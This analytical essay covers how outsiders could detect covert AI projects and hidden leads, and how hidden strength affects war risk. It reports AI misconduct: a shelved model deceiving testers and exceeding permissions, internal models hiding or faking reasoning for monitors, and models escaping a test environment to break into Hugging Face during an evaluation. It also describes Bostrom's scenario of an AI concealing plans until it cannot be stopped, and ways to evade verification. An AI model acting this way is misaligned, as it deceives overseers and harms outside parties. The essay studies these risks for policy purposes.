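Signs are much weaker evidence when they can share a cause. For example, each of five signs might independently appear 60% of the time with the programme and 20% without it. If there is also a 5% chance of an ordinary building boom that produces all five whether or not the programme exists, all five appear about 12.4% of the time with the programme and 5.0% without it. Seeing all five is then only about 2.5 times as likely with the programme, so the analyst's estimate that it exists rises from 1% to 2.4%.

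She would do better to look for one sign that the boom cannot produce. A sign that is a hundred times as likely with the programme as without it, as the debris of 1949 might have been, would raise her estimate from 2.4% back to 71%.

A rival can also mislead the analyst by faking or hiding signs. If there is no boom but a 1% chance that a rival without a programme would fake all five signs, her estimate of the probability of a programme is about 7% instead of 71%. A rival with a programme would try to hide signs. Suppose she sees only three of the five. Each sign is half as likely to be missing if there is a programme, so counting the two missing signs as evidence gives an estimate of about 6%. If the rival could easily have hidden those two, she should ignore their absence, and the estimate is about 21%.

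### What outsiders can measure in AI

Researchers have studied these signs mainly to learn whether countries could check that others were keeping an agreement to limit AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and ask how small a data centre can be before each search method fails. They measure size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that companies use to train AI models.

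Chip purchases are the easiest sign to count, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their essential parts. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Smaller companies and unknown owners had the remaining 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, but that around a million might remain untraced.

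An analyst can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has identified together hold only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments could also ask suppliers for records of other specialised equipment.

Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,000 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. Smaller data centres are much harder to distinguish from other buildings.

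| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Known data centres at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

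The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Anybody searching a whole country would also need to know its false alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

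Electricity companies can see a steady load of 10 MW but cannot tell what the customer is using it for. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and smelters and chemical plants also run day and night. Foreign analysts usually cannot see the bills at all. A state might also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. They also note that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, the same computing would need about a quarter of the electricity after three years.

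A data centre with its own power station would still give off heat. Putting the computers under the sea might get rid of that heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, 2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal an underwater data centre. Teague writes that it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train frontier models.

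A small hidden site matters if it can carry out a banned training run. Four of the eight proposals ban runs above a certain number of calculations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a thousand of them would reach the lowest limit in 29 days, and satellites might well miss a site of that size. Reaching the highest limit would take 100,000 H100s about 289 days. A site that large is hard to conceal, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could still hide one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

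The human signs are harder to measure. Anyone can follow hiring through job advertisements and professional profiles, but a company can move its own staff to a secret project without advertising. Only two of the eight proposals include monitoring where researchers work, and nobody seems to have tested how often it would succeed. Five include protection for whistleblowers. A whistleblower could reveal what a model can do, which a satellite cannot, but nobody can predict when one will come forward, and Grimes's two leak rates are too far apart to help predict this.

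Intelligence agencies and telecommunications companies can watch a site's network traffic. A data centre that serves the public exchanges a lot of data with its customers, but one that trains a model may send most of its data between its own machines. Low external traffic at a large site might therefore be suspicious, though a cloud company could hide the training among its ordinary business. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a site this method could find, because the site's operator could suppress the signal.

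The sign Flerov noticed, that research had stopped being published, works poorly for AI today. Leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a company's silence is only weak evidence that it has found something extraordinary. Silence would be more informative if several laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on a whole subject, particularly one they had published on freely until then.

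### Whether a large AI project could stay secret

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States could not hide a project to build superintelligence from China. Rivals could monitor the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, and might attack it. The same visibility would let countries check compliance with an agreement not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think these checks could work even though AI has many civilian uses, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres. They concede in a footnote that such a project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training over many sites or better algorithms made training much cheaper.

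The measurements support the view that new construction is hard to hide. Nobody could be confident of secretly building a site for several hundred thousand chips, because the chips, power supply and cooling would each give investigators a lead. But a company that already runs such a site does not need to build another, and outsiders may know the site's size to within a few per cent without knowing whether its machines are answering customers' questions or training a much better model.

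Compute shows the scale of an effort but not what the developer has learned. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute. Its 100 MW data centre could then do what would take a rival 1,000 MW, with no change in its electricity use. The laboratory could also test the model inside the same building, without anything like the Soviet bomb test. Baker and colleagues note that a violator who used AI only within one organisation, such as for AI research, could delay the wider effects that might reveal the violation.

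An agreement could still work despite these objections, because inspectors could go inside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe methods such as cameras, power and network measurements at the chips, and repeating a declared calculation to see whether it gives the same result. They expect monitoring known chips to remain easier than finding hidden ones as the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls. All of this requires the owner's cooperation, so without an agreement a rival has to judge from outside.

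Katzke and Futerman are therefore probably right that a rival would notice a new project on the largest scale. But the project would provoke the reaction they fear only if the rival also realised that the United States was close to superintelligence. The rival could not establish that just by seeing a data centre, much as the CIA knew about the Soviet bomb programme but not when the bomb would be ready.

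How soon outsiders would discover a covert project is even less certain. This depends partly on what intelligence agencies can do, which they do not publish. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite searches, chip records and human sources each have an independent 3% chance of exposing the project in any month. Their combined chance is then about 9% a month, and the project has about an even chance of staying hidden for at least seven and a half months. If its owner needs only six months, it has a 58% chance of finishing undetected. If each method has a 1% monthly chance instead, that rises to 83%.

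Trials could replace these invented rates with measured ones. A government could secretly set up data centres of different sizes, some disguised and some not, and ask a separate team to find them among thousands of ordinary buildings. The team's misses, false alarms and search times would show how small a site has to be to escape notice. A second trial would test what outsiders can learn about a data centre they already know about. Forecasters would regularly estimate the abilities of each laboratory's best unreleased model using only outside signs, while an auditor kept the laboratories' actual test results sealed for a year. If the forecasts turned out to be close to those results, Katzke and Futerman's stronger claim would be much better supported. If the forecasters could locate the data centres but not tell which laboratory was ahead, a laboratory could have a hidden lead even while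 everybody was watching its data centre.

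## How a laboratory or state could hold a hidden lead in AI

Every company that builds frontier models holds a small hidden lead for part of the year, because its staff use and test new models before outsiders can. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which was a gold-medal score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had given an AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold, on slightly stricter terms. An OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison wrote that people at AI companies usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". In this case the public heard almost at once, and the result surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers.

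### What companies have kept inside

OpenAI showed results from unreleased models several times in 2026. In February it ran one on ten unpublished research problems (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The company first claimed six correct solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946.

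The largest disclosure came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing each. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Outsiders now knew that the model existed and roughly how good it was at mathematics, but not how OpenAI had trained it or when anyone else could use it.

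Companies also keep some models in-house because the models are not safe enough to sell. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model deceived testers more often than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that falls short of that bar might still meet a lower one for internal work.

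| Model | Earliest public evidence of its existence inside the company | First outside access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Training finished in January 2026 | April 2026, for selected organisations | About three months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematical results published on 1 August 2026 | September 2026 | At least one month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September 2026 | None | Successor released seven weeks later |
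| OpenAI's mathematics model | Results announced in September 2026 | None by 24 November | At least seven weeks |

The January date comes from the economics blog Noahpinion, which also says that Anthropic began using the model internally in February. The August results appeared in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Most of these gaps are minimums, because a model may have worked well for weeks before the company mentioned it. The table also omits any model that a company has kept entirely secret.

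*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some staff wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But neither company's published reply denied that the models existed, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

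In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the measured log-perplexity of the company's models before the later stages of training. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4's score of 0.91 to 40%. The model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, or 47%.

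Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Microsoft, which has the same test data, replied with a score of 0.819 for its own model, and so learned that its model was close to an OpenAI model from earlier in the year. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows another gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

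A rival that relied on perplexity alone could be badly misled. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was much more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years by training models to reason at length, which does not lower their perplexity.

### How long a lead lasts

Measurements of how far other developers lag usually compare released models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old and cover general ability, so the lag in a particular skill, such as attacking software, may be longer or shorter.

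The Chinese company Z.ai claimed in August 2026 that its model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. Nobody had independently verified its figures when Noahpinion reported them.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
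| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Even by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 only at finding flaws. In the timed test, it completed barely half as many tasks as Mythos 5 in six hours. It completed another 25 in the last four hours, compared with 66 for Mythos 5.

More generally, Noahpinion points out that the time between two releases can differ from the real lag between the developers. The real lag is the time between the releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had finished training Mythos Preview three months before announcing it. If Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for one month, the lag is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. This assumes that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, which the figures for Mythos 5 do not establish.

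A lead in months can be converted into a difference in ability. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every D months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of

2^(L/D).

If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, a leader with a four-month lead has a model that can do tasks twice as long as its rival's can. When the rival's model can do eight-hour tasks, the leader's can do 16-hour ones. With a six-month lead, the leader's model could do tasks 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time is seven months, as METR found in its earlier research, a four-month lead allows tasks only about 1.5 times as long.

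A twofold lead in task length may not matter much if the rival can split a 16-hour task into two eight-hour ones and have a person join the results. It matters far more if the task cannot be split or the leader's model has just crossed a threshold, as Mythos Preview did in attacking Firefox. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places GPT-6 Astra above such a threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If only one state had this ability for four months, it could use it against rivals who were still preparing for something weaker.

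### Whether a hidden lead would grow

A lead would last longer if the leader could use its better model to build the next one faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that expects this to make even a small lead insurmountable. In this view, once AI does nearly all AI research, the company with the best model also has the best researchers, so the gap can only widen. The argument assumes that AI can also overcome shortages of compute and energy, and that the company keeps control of what it builds.

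A simple model, not taken from Amadori and colleagues, shows what has to be true for the gap to widen. Let k be how much each month of lead speeds up the leader's research relative to the rival's, and c the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by copying, hiring people and reading papers. A lead that starts at L₀ months is, after t months,

L = L₀e^((k − c)t).

If each month of lead adds 5 percentage points to the leader's advantage in research speed, a four-month lead makes its research 20% faster than the rival's. With no copying, that lead grows to 7.3 months in a year. If the rival closes 8% of the gap each month by copying, the lead shrinks to 2.8 months over the same period.

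Keeping a model internal makes c smaller, because rivals cannot query the model to distil it. It may also make k smaller, because the company earns less from customers and can buy less compute. The company can limit the lost revenue by selling an older model while its researchers use the new one.

A lead can grow in this way without research accelerating indefinitely. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by a larger factor than the difficulty of the next improvement increases. Suppose the first improvement takes six months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 4.5 and 3.4 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each takes three times as much work, they take 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows even though the researchers work faster after each improvement.

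OpenAI's evidence suggests that automation has had a limited effect so far. Its perplexity scores improved much faster in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. These are a well-placed insider's judgements, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the causes.

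Pachocki nevertheless thinks that a rapid series of discoveries about training could come as soon as 2027. He points to mathematics, where a modest improvement in perplexity was followed by solutions to one open problem after another. But a model can complete a proof by reasoning alone, while a new training method has to be tested, which weakens the comparison. Pachocki himself notes that AI research relies more on experiments. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of research time, doing everything else instantly would make research only 2.5 times faster. AI could raise this limit by choosing better experiments or making them smaller.

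People's impressions of how much AI speeds them up are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. But a laboratory that estimates its research speed by asking its staff could make the same mistake and so misjudge whether its lead was growing.

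The best available test of whether better models speed up research would be for a laboratory to give some teams its newest internal model and others last year's, with the same compute, and compare what they achieve after several months. No laboratory has published such a result. The evidence suggests that research inside the leading companies is somewhat faster, but it does not show that the speedup can sustain itself.

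### Four accounts of a covert lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known account of the idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether the leading project gets one depends mainly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes three weeks, a project with a four-month lead finishes before its nearest rival starts. If it takes five years, the rival stays only four months behind unless the lead grows.

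Bostrom's argument therefore depends mostly on the speed of this transition. OpenAI's scores rose over years from GPT-3.5 to its current models, and rose much faster at the end. That is closer to Bostrom's slower cases, but it is weak evidence, because Mills's sources say internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. If so, the most important part of the transition is still to come.

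Bostrom also describes a phase of covert preparation in which the AI itself holds the secret. It behaves cooperatively while it is weak and hides its plans from its developers until they can no longer stop it. This works only if the AI can deceive the people who monitor it for long enough. Mills's sources say that some internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. OpenAI noticed GPT-6.1's deceptive behaviour before release, so developers can detect at least some deception, but as with intruders in a network, they do not know how many cases they have missed.

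*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain that keeps its best models for its own research while the public uses older or weaker ones. AI makes the company's progress on training methods 50% faster early in the story and 50 times faster by September 2027. The lead is hidden mainly from the public, since Chinese spies steal one of the models. A whistleblower later reveals the dangers of another.

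Most of the story's later events depend on research speeding up from 1.5 to 50 times its original pace. The 1.5 figure is believable given what OpenAI reports. For research to go 50 times faster, the parts that AI cannot speed up must have taken no more than 2% of the original time. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that very capable AI would waste far fewer experiments, but nobody has yet shown an improvement close to this size.

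Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, "behind closed doors". A company can use them to automate the work of its scarce research staff and speed up its own progress without regulators or competitors seeing. Apollo worries that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the design of its successors, and that a company could accumulate great power without anyone noticing.

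Companies already have models privately before they release them. The claim that they would stop releasing their best models altogether is harder to support. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, and it published its mathematical results when it could have kept them secret. But a company would need no revenue from its best model if an older one earned enough to pay for the compute. One sign of this would be that a company's spending on compute kept rising while its public models stopped improving.

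ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* presents three scenarios for what might happen when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. Another suggests how this could happen without a deliberate plan. Officials have to evaluate a model before release, and none wants the blame for what happens afterwards, so they keep evaluating it. Meanwhile, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, uses the model to hack foreign targets.

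This arrangement would last only if the government could accept the cost of not selling the model. In ChinaTalk's story, it eventually ends because American models keep improving and other Chinese laboratories develop similar ones. Z.ai's open release of GLM-5.3 is also evidence against the black-box scenario, although Beijing might apply stricter rules to a model that fully matched Mythos. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

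In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the security expert Alex Stamos says it is quite possible that China privately has very good models and calls it arrogant to assume otherwise. He offers no evidence that it does, and a secret Chinese project would face the same shortages of advanced chips as the developers of China's public models. Still, comparing released models could misstate the American lead, because Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

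A government could gain a hidden lead through a model it did not build. ChinaTalk says that concern about Mythos led the White House to create what amounts to a system of prior approval for frontier models. Officials who must approve a model learn what it can do before foreign rivals do, and an intelligence agency with early access could use it in the meantime.

### What brings a hidden lead into the open

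Companies have commercial reasons to show what they can do. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the October manuscripts could help OpenAI's planned stock market launch by making its models look close to human-level intelligence. Mathematicians want disclosure too. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group OpenAI consulted had urged companies to publish mathematical results promptly, with details of the model, prompts and compute.

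Legal and political pressures also encourage secrecy. Anthropic is in a legally sensitive "quiet period" until 14 December after selling shares to the public, and thezvi thinks this may discourage it from publishing perplexity scores. In June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company shut off access to them for everyone. Axios suggests that American companies may now be wary of showing their most capable models in case the government intervenes again. Export controls meant to protect a lead from foreign rivals could therefore also make that lead harder for outsiders to detect.

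Most safety rules were written for models that would be released to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised companies' safety policies for focusing on testing before release, even though a model could already be dangerous inside the company. Laws have only partly addressed this risk.

| Law | What it requires | Main limit for internal models |
|---|---|---|
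| EU AI Act | Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training calculations | It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and some purely internal use |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The summaries are exempt from public records requests |
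| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them | A model that causes no incident gives no reason for such a report |

The European exemption for internal use does not apply if the use is essential to a product or service that the company supplies to others. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that only helps to design the next product is essential in this sense. California's law is the clearest about internal models, but it requires companies to report catastrophic risk rather than ability. A company could truthfully report a low risk while having a model that doubled the speed of its research. Even a full report would go to officials in Sacramento rather than to competitors or foreign governments.

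Staff may reveal more than the law requires. Mills's two dozen sources described the existence and rough strength of unreleased models, but not the methods behind them. After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the American people deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. He urged fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority.

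A model's actions can also reveal a hidden lead. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to do better on an evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own models were responsible until 20 July, according to its later technical report, so outsiders saw what the models could do before the company knew it had anything to disclose.

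## How hidden strength changes the chance of war

Ultra came too late to affect whether Britain and Germany went to war. A state that gains a secret advantage in peacetime must still negotiate its disputes with a rival that misjudges its strength, and the secret may determine whether they settle or fight.

### Why war needs an explanation

War destroys lives and resources, so two states would both do better to agree in advance to divide what they dispute roughly as they expect fighting would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is why states fight anyway. Even if each side expected to gain by fighting, that doesn't explain the war, since each could have gained more from the right deal.

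Suppose A and B are disputing a province worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war, and the whole province, with probability p. War would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. On average A gets p − a by fighting, and B gets 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer a settlement that gives A a share x if

p − a < x < p + b.

These settlements make up the bargaining range. If p is 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, A should accept anything above 0.4 and B should concede anything below 0.6. The range is as wide as the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs something.

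The argument assumes that the states do not seek risk and can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to divide, but Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war because states can add money or other issues to the bargain. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of its wars, which leaves out leaders who profit from war while others fight.

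On these assumptions, Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. A state may have private information about its strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it. Or the states may know of a good bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

### How a secret closes the bargaining range

Suppose A now breaks B's cipher, which raises A's chance of winning to 0.75. A needs a share of at least 0.65 to stay at peace. B still believes A's chance is 0.5, so it will concede at most 0.6, and no settlement satisfies both. If B knew the truth, both would accept any share for A between 0.65 and 0.85.

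Let h be A's hidden strength, meaning the difference between its true chance of winning and the chance B gives it. The range closes when

h > a + b.

Here h is 0.25 and the joint cost of war is 0.2. The more destructive a war would be, the more B can misjudge before the range closes. If war would cost each side half the value of the province, the joint cost would be 1, and no secret could close the range because B's estimate cannot be wrong by more than 1.

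A could tell B that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak state would say the same to get a better deal. Fearon shows that B should generally ignore such a claim if A gives up nothing by making it. A could prove its strength by showing B a decrypt, but B would then change its cipher. A's chance of winning would fall back to 0.5, and the most it could get in a settlement would be 0.6. Fighting is worth 0.65, so A keeps quiet and fights. Revealing the secret could leave A better off only if its chance of winning would still be at least 0.55 after B's countermeasure. Green and Long describe the same choice between revealing and concealing in peacetime, but here the alternative to revealing is war.

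B may suspect that A has a secret and still risk war. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has one, and B can make one final offer. A would accept 0.65 with or without the secret, which would leave B with 0.35. If B instead offers 0.4, the least A would accept without the secret, B has a 90% chance of keeping 0.6 and a 10% chance of fighting a war worth 0.15 to it, for an average of about 0.56. B should make the low offer unless it thinks the secret is more than about 56% likely.

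Hard bargaining of this kind can cause a war even when the secret is small enough to leave a settlement that both sides would accept. If the cipher had raised A's chance of winning to only 0.65, B would have accepted A's minimum of 0.55 rather than fight, but it would still have offered only 0.4.

Fearon's best example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. If "almost certain" means 95%, the two estimates add up to 145%. There would have been room for a deal only if the two sides' combined losses from war exceeded 45% of the value of what was at stake. Russia had refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise, largely because it thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan could not have corrected this belief without explaining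 how it planned to win, which would have helped Russia prepare.

### Choosing to keep a rival guessing

In the cipher example, A already has a secret. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) ask where such secrets come from. In their models, two states begin with no private information. They invest in military strength, then bargain, and fight if bargaining fails. Each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

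If B were sure that A had bought 100 tanks and always offered a deal on that basis, A could secretly buy 50, get the same deal and save the money. B would foresee this, so it could not stay sure. This reasoning depends on A being able to hide its purchases. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) reports that Meirowitz and Sartori find that peace returns if states can reveal their strength perfectly.

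States have sometimes found ways to reveal their strength without losing their advantage. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Union officer named Wilder was defending Munfordville, Kentucky, and had refused several demands to surrender because he thought the Confederates might be bluffing. A Confederate commander then let him ride along their lines and count the guns. Wilder saw that his position was hopeless and surrendered without another battle. The Confederates lost nothing by showing him their army of about 24,000, because he could do nothing to counter it.

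In Lindsey's own model, a state may refuse to reveal its strength even when it can prove it at no cost. Both sides know the balance of forces, but only the attacker knows how good its alternative plan of attack is. If war comes, the defender must choose which approach to guard. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of success if the defender guards the wrong place and 40% if it guards the right one. If the attacker reveals the plan, it gets a settlement worth 0.4. If it says nothing and the defender is equally likely to guard either place, the attacker wins 60% of the time. After subtracting a war cost of 0.1, fighting is worth 0.5 to the attacker, more than the settlement.

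The United States faced a similar choice with the atomic bomb in 1945. Officials considered demonstrating it to Japan but rejected the idea, partly because Japan might have moved American prisoners near likely targets or concentrated its fighters against the bombers.

In Lindsey's model, a defender that thinks a strong attacker is likely enough makes an offer good enough to keep the peace, so private information about military plans does not always lead to war. Surprise affects the risk of war most when it is moderately valuable. The attacker has no reason to hide its plan when surprise is worth little, and the defender makes concessions to avoid surprise when it is worth a great deal.

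A defender can make a more generous offer to avoid a surprise only if it has thought of that surprise. Lindsey assumes that the defender knows the attacker may have a better plan and how much that plan could be worth. A government as sure of its ciphers as Germany's was would have seen no reason to offer more.

### Attacks on a suspected build-up

Hidden strength can also affect whether a rival attacks preventively, meaning that it attacks now because it expects the other side to be stronger later. Fearon argues that such wars happen because the rising state cannot make certain promises credible.

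Suppose the province yields 1 unit a year and B values each year at 90% of the year before. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but will rise to 0.75 next year and stay there. War would cost B 1 unit. If B fights now, it can expect half of the province's total value of 10 units, minus the cost of war, which leaves 4 units. If B waits, A can demand 0.85 of the province every year from next year on, so B gets only 2.35 units in total even if it keeps the whole province this year. A would gladly promise to demand less, but nobody could make it keep the promise, so B attacks even if it doesn't fear an invasion.

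If A's growing strength is completely hidden, B expects to keep its usual share and has no reason to attack. But B will then offer A too little next year, when A may be strong enough to prefer war. Secrecy can therefore protect A while it is catching up and cause a war afterward.

A rival that only suspects a build-up may be more dangerous than one that can see it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state, A, that decides whether to pay for a military programme that would make it stronger in the next period. Its rival, B, may detect the programme before choosing whether to make an offer or attack, and an attack stops the programme. If B can see everything, the threat of attack deters A and there is no war. But if A has a good chance of hiding the programme, A may build it and B may attack without conclusive evidence.

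The online appendix, which Debs and Monteiro (2016) later corrected, gives the exact conditions. The table applies them to a case where the programme costs A 0.1 and would be worth 0.4 to A if completed, and where a preventive war would cost the two sides a combined 0.2.

| Chance that B detects the programme | Chance that A builds | Chance of preventive war | Share of these wars fought against an A that built nothing |
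|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | No wars |

At a detection rate of 75%, A has only a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.4, so its expected gain of 0.1 no longer exceeds the programme's cost. Below that rate, neither side can behave predictably, because if A always built, B would always attack and A would waste its money, but if A never built, B would never attack and A could safely build. A builds more often as detection improves from 0% to 50% because seeing nothing reassures B more.

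The high chances of war come partly from the chosen numbers and partly from the lack of other options in the model, such as inspections. In a longer version, B can pay A not to build, but this does not always work, because war would save B from making further payments.

In the top row of the table, B attacks even though it has no chance of detecting the programme, because it knows that A could build one and what A would gain from it. A rival that had never thought of the possibility would not attack.

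Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) also accounts for a weapons programme's progress. One state takes an uncertain amount of time to develop a nuclear weapon, and its rival sees the work imperfectly. The rival's decision to attack therefore depends on how close it thinks the weapon is to completion, as well as on whether it knows of the programme. A preventive attack makes little sense if the rival thinks it can safely wait.

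Suppose another year of peace is worth 0.5 units to B, and B would lose 4 units if it failed to attack in time. B should wait while it thinks the chance of completion within the year is below 12.5%, and attack once it thinks the chance is higher. Hiding progress can therefore prevent an attack even when everybody knows about the programme. For example, an American leader who believed the CIA's prediction, which put the first Soviet bomb too late, had no reason to think that 1949 was the last chance to attack. An intelligence service that predicted a bomb too early could cause an unnecessary war.

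### Knowing the rival

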